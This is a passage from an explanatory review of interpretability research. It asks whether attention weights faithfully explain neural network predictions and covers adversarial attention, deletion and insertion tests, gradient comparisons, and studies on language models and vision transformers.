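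Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but barely changed the prediction. The search maximised the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original weights, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. It allowed the output to move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. For many texts the search got close to the maximum divergence. For the film review it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output remained 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for that output.

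A tolerance of 0.01 allows large changes in a classifier's internal score when its output is close to 0 or 1. If the classifier ends in the usual sigmoid function, which converts any score to an output between 0 and 1, a score of about −4.6 gives an output of 0.01. The search may then use any weights that give a score below about −3.9, because the output stays between 0 and 0.02.

Jain and Wallace regarded the diabetes summaries as an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that gave the same result. They guessed that a few words in these summaries almost determine the diagnosis, so the prediction fails when the model attends to other words.

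### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months. One of their objections was that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". The weights come from a component that was trained together with the rest of the network, so the parts depend on each other. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and replaced them with numbers that no trained model had produced. This showed that other weights exist, but not that a model exists that would assign them. Their search also treated every text separately, so the replacement weights didn't have to follow a consistent rule across texts. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find its success surprising.

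Their other objection was that a valid explanation need not be unique. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that several plausible explanations may exist and that the attention component might assign a low likelihood to their replacement weights, but they argued that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them.

The objection about detached weights doesn't justify dismissing the experiment altogether, because replacing one component's output is an ordinary way to find out how much the later components depend on it. But the objection does refute the claim that the replacement heatmap is as good an explanation as the original.

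### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests of their own, which they ran on six of the classification data sets.

**Uniform weights.** They trained the same network with every word's weight fixed at the same value, which should lower performance if attention matters to the task. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They wrote that attention "is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from the later tests. But the uniform network could adapt to equal weights during training, so a small drop shows that the task does not require attention, not that the ordinary model ignores its weights. Leaving out the news data also does not make the correlations between attention and gradients look stronger,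 because they were about as strong on AG News, where attention hardly helped, as on IMDB.

**Random seeds.** Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same setup produce somewhat different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models to see how much the attention weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking. This variation can also count against attention. If eight equally good models highlight different words, a heatmap from one of them may reveal little about how such models solve the task, though it could still be right about its own model.

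**Weights as a guide.** They next took the attention weights from the trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with different weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
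| Trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that they encode a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. The result is evidence about which words are informative, but not about which ones the recurrent model relied on. The weights may also convey the recurrent model's prediction, since it had processed the whole text before assigning them. This would happen if, for example, it tends to give harsh words more weight in reviews it classifies as negative.

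**A trained adversary.** The last row of the table comes from a model built to meet their own objection. Instead of altering weights text by text, they trained a whole new network to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away. For each text the training process minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the two models' outputs, KL is a measure of how far the adversary's weights $\alpha_a$ are from the original weights $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts. The resulting weights come from a real attention component that follows one rule for all texts.

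On IMDB, the attention of one such adversary diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, out of a possible 0.69, while its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's. Its outputs differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 for a network trained only to imitate the original, with no incentive to change its attention. On Diabetes, performance suffered more, with the F1 score falling to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the effect in the earlier experiment "a considerable exaggeration". In one IMDB sentence, the text-by-text search had put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

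They put more emphasis on how poorly the adversaries' weights worked as guides. The IMDB adversary matched the original model's accuracy, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 with its weights, well below its score with equal weights. Anemia was the exception, which they attributed to its imbalanced classes and small number of predictive words. These results show that the original weights have something the adversarial ones lack. But the IMDB adversary was accurate even though the words it attended to were poor guides to the label. In that model at least, a heatmap was a bad indication of where the useful information lay, and a user could not have known this from the model's accuracy.

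### Where the two sides agreed

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the earlier paper's correlation results "convincing" and aimed their experiments elsewhere. According to *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint retrospective by Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected in an earlier blog post that rank correlation is not always appropriate. A post in reply agreed that a long tail of unimportant words can lower the correlations. It also agreed that one should study the attention component rather than a loose set of weights, but asked why researchers then print heatmaps for a handful of examples. It accepted that a prediction may have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

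The four tests do not answer that last question, which seems to be the central one. In the retrospective, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the data and the model, and that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because no correct explanation is known. They also give two readings of the adversarial results. One is that attention resists manipulation wherever the outputs change quickly as the weights change. The other is that the outputs change little everywhere and the variation between seeds is large, which is evidence against attention as an explanation.

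### Two imperfect measures

Premise 1 assumes that gradients and leave-one-out scores are good enough to judge attention by, but leave-one-out scores can be wrong. Both words in the "waste or boring" classifier get a leave-one-out score of zero, so attention weights that correctly picked out exactly these two words would not match the leave-one-out scores.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, examined how well the standard methods agree among themselves. They compared attention with five of them, on the same kind of recurrent model and on DistilBERT, for which they used attention rollout. Besides LIME, the methods included Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the two inputs. These are some of the average values of Kendall's τ, for film reviews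 (IMDB) and for sentence pairs (SNLI):

| Methods compared | Recurrent, IMDB | Recurrent, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

On DistilBERT, almost none of the methods agreed with each other. Attention agreed with DeepLIFT more than LIME did, so premise 1 would require rejecting LIME before attention. The only moderate correlations were between methods that work in largely the same way. Two approximations of Shapley values, which should estimate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.11 on the film reviews, so at least one of them must be a poor estimate. Neely and colleagues conclude that without an independent standard, a rank correlation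 shows only whether two rankings are similar, and they recommend that researchers stop using it to evaluate attention.

Their case is weaker for the models in the original dispute. On film reviews, the other methods largely agree with each other about the recurrent model, while attention gives different results. LIME works by deleting words and Integrated Gradients by following gradients, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a shared flaw. On sentence pairs, the methods no longer agree about the recurrent model either. The original correlations are therefore fair evidence against attention as an explanation in simple sentiment classifiers, but poor evidence in harder tasks.

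It is less clear that the choice of statistic matters. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that Kendall's τ harshly penalises tiny differences between words of about equal importance, and recommends Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves. Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson's correlation and got similar results. They do give an example of the problem, a sentence for which the methods highlight roughly the same words although the average τ is 0.01. They propose trying several methods and letting people check whether the explanations fit their intuition. This would measure plausibility, so a correct explanation of a model that relies on something odd would fail the check.

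### Information in the hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, studied hidden states, the vectors that the attention layer weighs, rather than words. They asked whether the states with the largest weights carry the most mutual information about the output, meaning that knowing the state removes the most uncertainty about what the model will predict.

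To estimate this, Wen and colleagues collected the top-weighted hidden state from every test text, then the second from every text, and so on. They sorted these states into 50 to 200 clusters and calculated, for each rank, how much information the cluster carries about the output. They then checked whether this information falls as the weights do, using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily. Over all data sets and encoders, τ averaged 0.80 for additive attention, the main type in the 2019 experiments, and 0.45 for a version of the dot-product attention that Transformers use. Additive attention on a recurrent network reached 0.92. When they fixed the attention scores and trained everything else, the correlation dropped on every data set, in most cases steeply. It held up when they fixed the hidden states and trained only the attention layer,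 so the attention layer evidently learns to find informative states.

These figures are much higher than those of Jain and Wallace, but they come from an easier test. Each one describes an average over a whole test set, so τ can be near 1 even if the top-weighted state is not the most informative one in many individual texts. A state can also be informative without the model relying on it. Hidden states are also distinct from the input words, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the link back to the model's input is still missing.

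Wen and colleagues repeated the measurement on adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and τ fell by no more than 0.09. They take this as a sign that attention is robust, but it can equally well count against the test. On AG News, the adversary's weights had a divergence of 0.664 from the original ones, close to the maximum, yet τ fell by only 0.05. Two models can highlight almost entirely different positions in the same text and both score nearly as well as possible, so a high score gives little assurance that a particular heatmap is right.

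Models with low correlations tended to spread their attention evenly, and a variant of the softmax that exaggerates differences between weights improved or preserved the correlation in 85 of 99 settings. Small differences in shade on an attention heatmap are therefore probably not worth interpreting.

### Language models

Transformers make all these experiments harder to set up. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 40 layers of 40 heads, produces 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens. They think attention is no longer very useful for explaining single predictions on the tasks researchers now care about, but is still important for studying how Transformers work. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, however, claims that the formal arguments against attention weights are incorrect, and that the part of the weights it isolates plays a causal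 role in the output on tasks that need context.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) is the nearest recent counterpart to the replacement experiments. In four small language models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2), Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in all layers and heads, rather than replacing the finished weights. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve on GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA and seemed to get worse on the larger one. On OPT, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

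Yet the tokens themselves did matter in some models. Dangal and Shakya found that replacing the prepositions before a target word in OPT harmed the prediction more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. They conclude that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. The experiment supports this only weakly. The average attention weight rose by a small absolute amount, from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. They confirmed the increase at a distance of five tokens but not at the 40 to 90 tokens where they report no effect on predictions, and the LLaMA results use only two random seeds each.

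Attention weights also vary between Transformer models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the average attention they received in variants of DistilBERT. The order of neighbouring tokens flipped in 14.5% of pairs between fine-tuned variants, and in 88% after random noise was added to the parameters. The noise was much larger than the changes from fine-tuning, so 14.5% is the better guide to ordinary training. The paper calls the result preliminary.

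### Weights and words

Replacing a weight and removing a word test different things. Suppose a recurrent network spreads the effect of "waste" so evenly that every hidden state in the review has a value of −3. Any set of attention weights then gives a score of −3, so shuffling them changes nothing. But deleting "waste" from the text could raise every value to 0.1 and flip the verdict. A heatmap that highlighted "waste" would mark the right word, even though the weight on it made no difference.

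A prediction can also depend on the attention weight a token receives without depending on the token itself. If a network gathers the meaning of a sentence in the hidden state of the full stop, moving the weight off the full stop could ruin the prediction. Deleting the full stop from the text might do no harm, because the network could gather the same meaning at the last word instead. The replacement experiments keep the hidden states fixed, so they measure how much the output depends on the weights but not how much it depends on the words.

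Correlations with leave-one-out scores do concern the words, and leave-one-out is the right standard for someone who wants to know what would happen if a single word were missing. For negative film reviews, a τ of 0.30 means that attention orders about 35% of word pairs differently from leave-one-out. That is a poor record, but most of those pairs contain two words that nobody would look at on a heatmap. Removal tests, which Serrano and Smith applied to attention in the same year, check whether the few highlighted words affect the decision more than others do.

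## Removing the highest-ranked features from a trained model

The usual removal test changes only the trained model's input. For an image, the experimenter divides the picture into patches, ranks them by attention and blanks them out, starting with the highest-ranked, recording the probability of the predicted class after each step. Plotting these probabilities against the share of patches removed gives a deletion curve. If the top-ranked patches matter most, the curve falls steeply at the start and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability rises early and the area under the curve is large. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) credit Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising both curves.

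Deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues expressed the same two ideas as formulas for text. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the probability a lot. Confusingly, it has a low sufficiency score, because its words alone preserve the probability. Either score can be negative, if the model becomes more confident after the change.

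Attention gives every word a weight and does not indicate where the highlighted part ends. DeYoung and colleagues therefore removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the drops:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of cut-offs, five in this case, and $r_k$ contains the words up to cut-off $k$. At $k=0$ no words are removed, so the drop is zero. The average drop measures the area between the deletion curve and the starting probability, so a large average drop corresponds to a small area under the deletion curve.

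### What a random order achieves

Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being negative. An experimenter removes three words in order of attention, and the probability falls to 0.85, then 0.60, then 0.55. The drops from the starting value are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.233. That looks like a success for attention. But when the experimenter removes three words in random order, the probability falls to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the mean drop is 0.200. Chance alone achieves 86% of the attention order's drop, so only 0.033 is left as evidence for the ranking. (Counting the untouched text as a fourth step, as the formula does, changes the means to 0.175 and 0.150 but not their ratio.)

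In the example, the random order is ahead after one removal, so someone who looked only at the top word would reach the opposite conclusion from someone who averaged over all three steps. A single random order may also do unusually well or badly by chance, so the experimenter needs many of them.

DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random runs. Their classifier put a recurrent network and an attention layer on top of BERT, and they compared attention with gradients and with LIME. These are the average drops in probability on five data sets:

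| Data set | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, removing the words ranked highest by attention caused more than twice the drop that removing random words did. On the other four data sets, random removal caused between 77% and 92% of the drop from attention-based removal. The sufficiency results were similar. On film reviews, keeping only the top-ranked words caused a drop of 0.097, compared with 0.330 for keeping random words. The two figures were identical on FEVER, and on e-SNLI attention did worse than random selection, with a drop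 of 0.583 compared with 0.487.

LIME has a large lead partly because it computes its scores from deletions, and the test also measures the effects of deletions. The lead is a good reason to prefer LIME for someone who wants to know what happens when words are missing, but a weaker reason to think that LIME describes the model's computation better. Attention was more plausible on five of the benchmark's seven data sets, meaning that its ranking agreed more closely than LIME's with the words annotators had marked, although LIME's comprehensiveness was higher on all seven.

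### Zeroing weights inside the model

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important hidden states. This is a less demanding standard than identifying important words, which they did not test. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, or predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Most of the detailed results come from a hierarchical model, which applies attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. They tested only the final attention layer.

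To remove a state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. The deletion rule for the two-word review uses the same calculation. Without rescaling, the mixture would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in the classifier's training.

Serrano and Smith first removed only the state with the highest weight and compared the effect with that of removing another state at random. Removing the top state nearly always changed the output probabilities more. In most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal, which is reassuring. But many differences in effect were close to zero even when the weights differed by 0.4. Removing the top state changed the predicted class, while removing the random one did not, for 8.7% of the Yahoo texts, 12.2% on IMDB, 7.6% on Amazon and 8.9% on Yelp. The reverse happened for between 1% and 3%. For 84% to 90% of texts,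 neither removal changed the predicted class. They found this surprising in models that usually attend to ten sentences or fewer, and suggested that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. Ideally, they would have compared attention with the smallest set of states that flips the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset, which takes far too long. They instead compared attention with three other orders: a random one, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and one based on the product of weight and gradient.

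Removing features in order of attention often flipped the decision with fewer removals than a random order, but it did much worse than the two gradient-based orders. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (a component that mixes information between words before the attention step), the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

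A small change to the three-word review from the discussion of the deletion rule shows how this can happen. Let "acting" have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.5, "superb" a weight of 0.3 and a value of 3, and "dull" a weight of 0.2 and a value of −2. The score is 0.75, so the verdict is positive. Removing words in order of attention weight starts with "acting", which raises the score to 1, and the verdict flips only when "superb" is removed too. In this simple model, the gradient of the score with respect to each weight is the word's value. Removing words in gradient order therefore starts with "superb", the word that most supports the verdict, and the score drops at once to about −0.21.

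In 14 of the 24 models, however, removing the top state by gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the top state by attention. A state may strongly support the decision but have such a small attention weight that removing it hardly matters. Ranking states by the product of weight and gradient avoids this problem. Removing the top state in that ranking flipped more decisions than removing the top state by attention in all 24 models. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. They also objected that some decisions flipped only after hundreds of states were removed, because a list that long explains little even if it is the shortest possible.

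### Deleting the words instead

Zeroing a word's attention weight leaves traces of the word in its neighbours' hidden states, but deleting the word from the text removes those too. A heatmap over words implies a claim about the words themselves, so deletion tests it more directly.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated the test with whole words deleted, on five data sets and five encoders. The table gives the average share of a text's tokens that they had to delete before the decision flipped:

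| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Ranking by gradients again worked better than ranking by attention with every encoder, so Serrano and Smith's result does not depend on zeroing attention weights. But the comparison did not include a random ranking, so it does not show how much better than chance attention does. Deleting the single word with the most attention flipped only 4.8% of decisions with BERT and 9.3% with the convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours.

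All three orders do worse as the encoder mixes words more widely. Serrano and Smith had found the same pattern. Their models without an encoder needed far fewer removals, and attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offer an explanation. They passed each hidden state of a recurrent classifier through the output layer on its own, as if it had all the attention. On AG News, a single state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887. If almost any state can produce the prediction alone, removing the most attended one will change little, whatever word is at that position.

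Two attempts to undo the mixing support this account. Tutek and Šnajder added a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. The average for single states on AG News fell to 0.615. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while ordinary performance fell by less than one point. The penalty makes the weights matter more, but this does not show that they rank the words correctly. Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied each state's contribution by a learned score for the word, regardless of its context. With the simplest version, the share of tokens that had to be removed in attention order to flip a decision fell from 0.57 to 0.45 for the GRU network and from 0.59 to 0.46 for BERT. It did not fall for the convolutional encoder or the one that processes words separately, which had less mixing to undo. The remedy is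 incomplete, since removing only the top word by attention flipped fewer decisions than before with every encoder except BERT.

### Which way a feature pushes

A word can strongly affect a prediction by opposing it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens with the feature that has the largest weight. They counted a violation when the weight was positive but removing the feature raised the probability of the predicted class, which meant the feature had opposed the prediction. They averaged the results over three removal methods: deleting the feature from the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a placeholder.

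The table gives the share of violations for attention and three modified versions. Yelp contains restaurant and business reviews, and VQA 2.0 contains questions about images.

| Score for each feature | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

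In the image questions, two out of five top-ranked features worked against the answer they seemed to explain. Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature supports or opposes an answer. But people who see "horrible" highlighted under a verdict of "negative" naturally take the word as a reason for the verdict, and the same highlighting on "good" would mislead them.

Liu and colleagues attribute attention's violations to its missing sign, but the lower rows of the table suggest that this is only part of the cause. Multiplying attention by the sign of the gradient corrects the direction without changing which feature ranks highest, and on AG News it reduces violations to 18%. Multiplying by the size of the gradient adds no sign but reduces them to 7%, because it puts a different feature at the top. Many of attention's violations therefore probably involve features that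 hardly affect the prediction, and whose small effects may be in either direction.

Average scores can hide these violations. On two of the image-question models, attention had a violation rate of about 40% but matched or beat attention × gradient on sufficiency and on a deletion score based on accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that these scores combine many features, and that lower-ranked features often do affect the prediction in the expected direction. They also found that violations became more common as they added layers to the network.

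### Language models

The largest recent comparison is Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, 500 examples each. For attention, they averaged the weights over all layers and heads. They kept the 20% of tokens that ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^{r}) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

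Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ the score when only the highlighted tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty text. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words retain 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%.

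Basu and Chakraborty then repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of these sets it beats, and chance would give 50%. They criticize ERASER for reporting raw scores without showing whether an explanation beats random tokens. This is a little unfair, because DeYoung and colleagues printed scores for a random baseline next to the others, but the win rate also shows how often the explanation wins on individual texts. The raw score and the win rate can differ greatly. In a related test on generated reasoning steps, one model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 out of 1 but a win rate of only 19%.

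They also removed the remaining 80% of tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with tokens from other examples. These are some of the win rates, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradients, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB reviews | 94.9 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2, IMDB reviews | 44.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
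| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7 | 42.7 | 60.7 |

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%. Gradients account for 14 of these and attention for four. Half of the 18 are within five points of 50%, about the margin of error, so they are indistinguishable from chance. Others are clearly worse. For Llama 3.1, gradients picked out "a" in several short reviews rather than the adjectives. On SST-2, which consists of single sentences, attention did better than gradients for all seven models.

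Gradients did better in the earlier studies, possibly because the experiments differ in two ways. Serrano and Smith took gradients with respect to the attention weights, while Basu and Chakraborty used them to score the tokens. The earlier flip tests also removed the top-ranked features, while this one keeps them. In a long review with many damning phrases, a fifth of the words may be enough for the verdict even though removing them would not change it. The high win rates on IMDB therefore do not show that the models needed the highlighted words.

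In 5 of 28 cases, attention passed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence under one removal method, deletion or replacement, but not the other. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, one method gave one of the best results and the other gave a result worse than chance. They conclude that faithfulness depends on the removal method and recommend reporting results from both. It seems more accurate to say that the measurement of faithfulness depends on the method, because the model's reliance on a word in the original text is the same whichever test is used. If the tests disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to that reliance. Text with words deleted or replaced also differs from what the models saw in training, which makes either result harder to interpret.

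Finally, they compared the win rates on e-SNLI with how much the highlighted tokens overlapped with the words people had marked as reasons. For three models, the correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but the results rule out a strong one. Choosing the explanation that looked most sensible would not have helped identify the more faithful one.

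### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, so attention and rollout both produce a map over the image. Poolpol and colleagues tested such maps on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free, removing patches by blocking attention to them. The other methods they tested included Grad-CAM, which uses gradients for a chosen class to weight the network's internal activity, and gradient attention rollout, which uses such gradients in the rollout calculation.

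| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |

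Attention clearly beat chance but clearly lost to the methods that explain a particular class. To find out why, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. These maps then lost their advantage, and Grad-CAM fell behind attention. Attention therefore seems to have done worse mainly because it gives one map for all classes, though the averaging may also have damaged the gradient-based maps in other ways. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. This doesn't invalidate the test, since a poor model also relies on some features, but the methods may rank differently on a better model. The ranking also depended on how Poolpol and colleagues removed patches. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of fill colours, similarly reports that deletion rankings for a vision transformer change too much with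 the fill value to be reliable.

Rollout also came last in *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), which compared four methods on everyday photographs. The experiment removed 196 patches one by one, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order, and used the area between the two curves as the score. A random ranking would score about zero. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the best method 0.38. The gap was much wider on two-class subsets of the VOC and COCO collections, where rollout scored 0.15 against the best method's 0.46 on VOC, and 0.18 against 0.44 on COCO. If each of those images shows objects of two classes, the wider gap is expected, because rollout highlights the same patches whichever class the model predicts.

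Adding gradients to rollout does not always make it perform as well as Grad-CAM. The two methods tied on deletion in the MRI study, but *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM outperformed gradient attention rollout on both curves for four architectures.

Rollout has a better record in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, where a small vision transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks. The transformer's predicted probability fell nearly to chance once 40% of the pixels were removed. But this comparison changes the model along with the explanation, and a model that loses confidence quickly no matter which pixels are removed will have a small deletion area even if the ranking is poor. The result shows that the transformer and rollout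 together do well on the test. Only a comparison of several rankings on the same transformer could show how much rollout contributes.

### When attention rankings pass

Attention weights usually beat a random ranking in tests of whether the top-ranked features matter at all. They do best when the encoder mixes little information between words, and on sentiment tasks, where a few words provide most of the evidence. They beat chance by only a small margin on DeYoung and colleagues' question-answering and claim-checking tasks. They usually do worse than rankings that use gradients of the decision with respect to those weights, and they usually fail to show which features supported one class over another.

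Even these rules have many exceptions in language models. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded GPT-2's instruction for SST-2 in five ways, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73%. On French film reviews, GPT-2's attention won only 16% of comparisons, while Llama 3.1's won 81%. Results for one combination of model, language and prompt are therefore little help in predicting results for another.

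Beating chance is also a low standard, because a ranking can do it without any information about the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025) included maps of where people look in its tests of a large vision-language model. These maps predicted the model's behaviour better than its own attention weights did. Over the first 30% of patches removed, the human maps had a deletion area of 0.589 (lower is better), compared with 0.723 for raw attention and 0.901 for rollout. People look at the part of an image that answers the question, and a competent model has to use much the same part.

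## Unfamiliar inputs, duplicate information and retraining

A deletion test feeds a trained model inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as photographs covered in grey patches or reviews with a fifth of their words missing. If the model then fails, it may have relied on the missing features, or it may handle unfamiliar inputs badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet test photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and these networks got 63.53% right, so most of the useful information was still in the images but the original network could not use it.

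The original network failed because of distribution shift, meaning that the test images differed too much from the training images. A random-deletion baseline only partly corrects for this. The comparison is fair if both kinds of deletion make the images equally unfamiliar to the network. But random deletion scatters gaps across the whole image, while deletion guided by an attention map may remove one connected region, and a classifier may cope better with one pattern than the other. Also, once random deletion has lowered accuracy to 0.5%, no ranking can lower it much further.

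### Why strange inputs distort the score

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a classifier that uses two features to separate red points from blue ones. The boundary between the classes follows the points where there are data, but elsewhere it depends on accidents such as the random values training started from. Setting the second feature to zero moves the red points into an empty region that the classifier happens to label blue, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. This makes the second feature look like the important one, although the first is enough to tell the colours apart.

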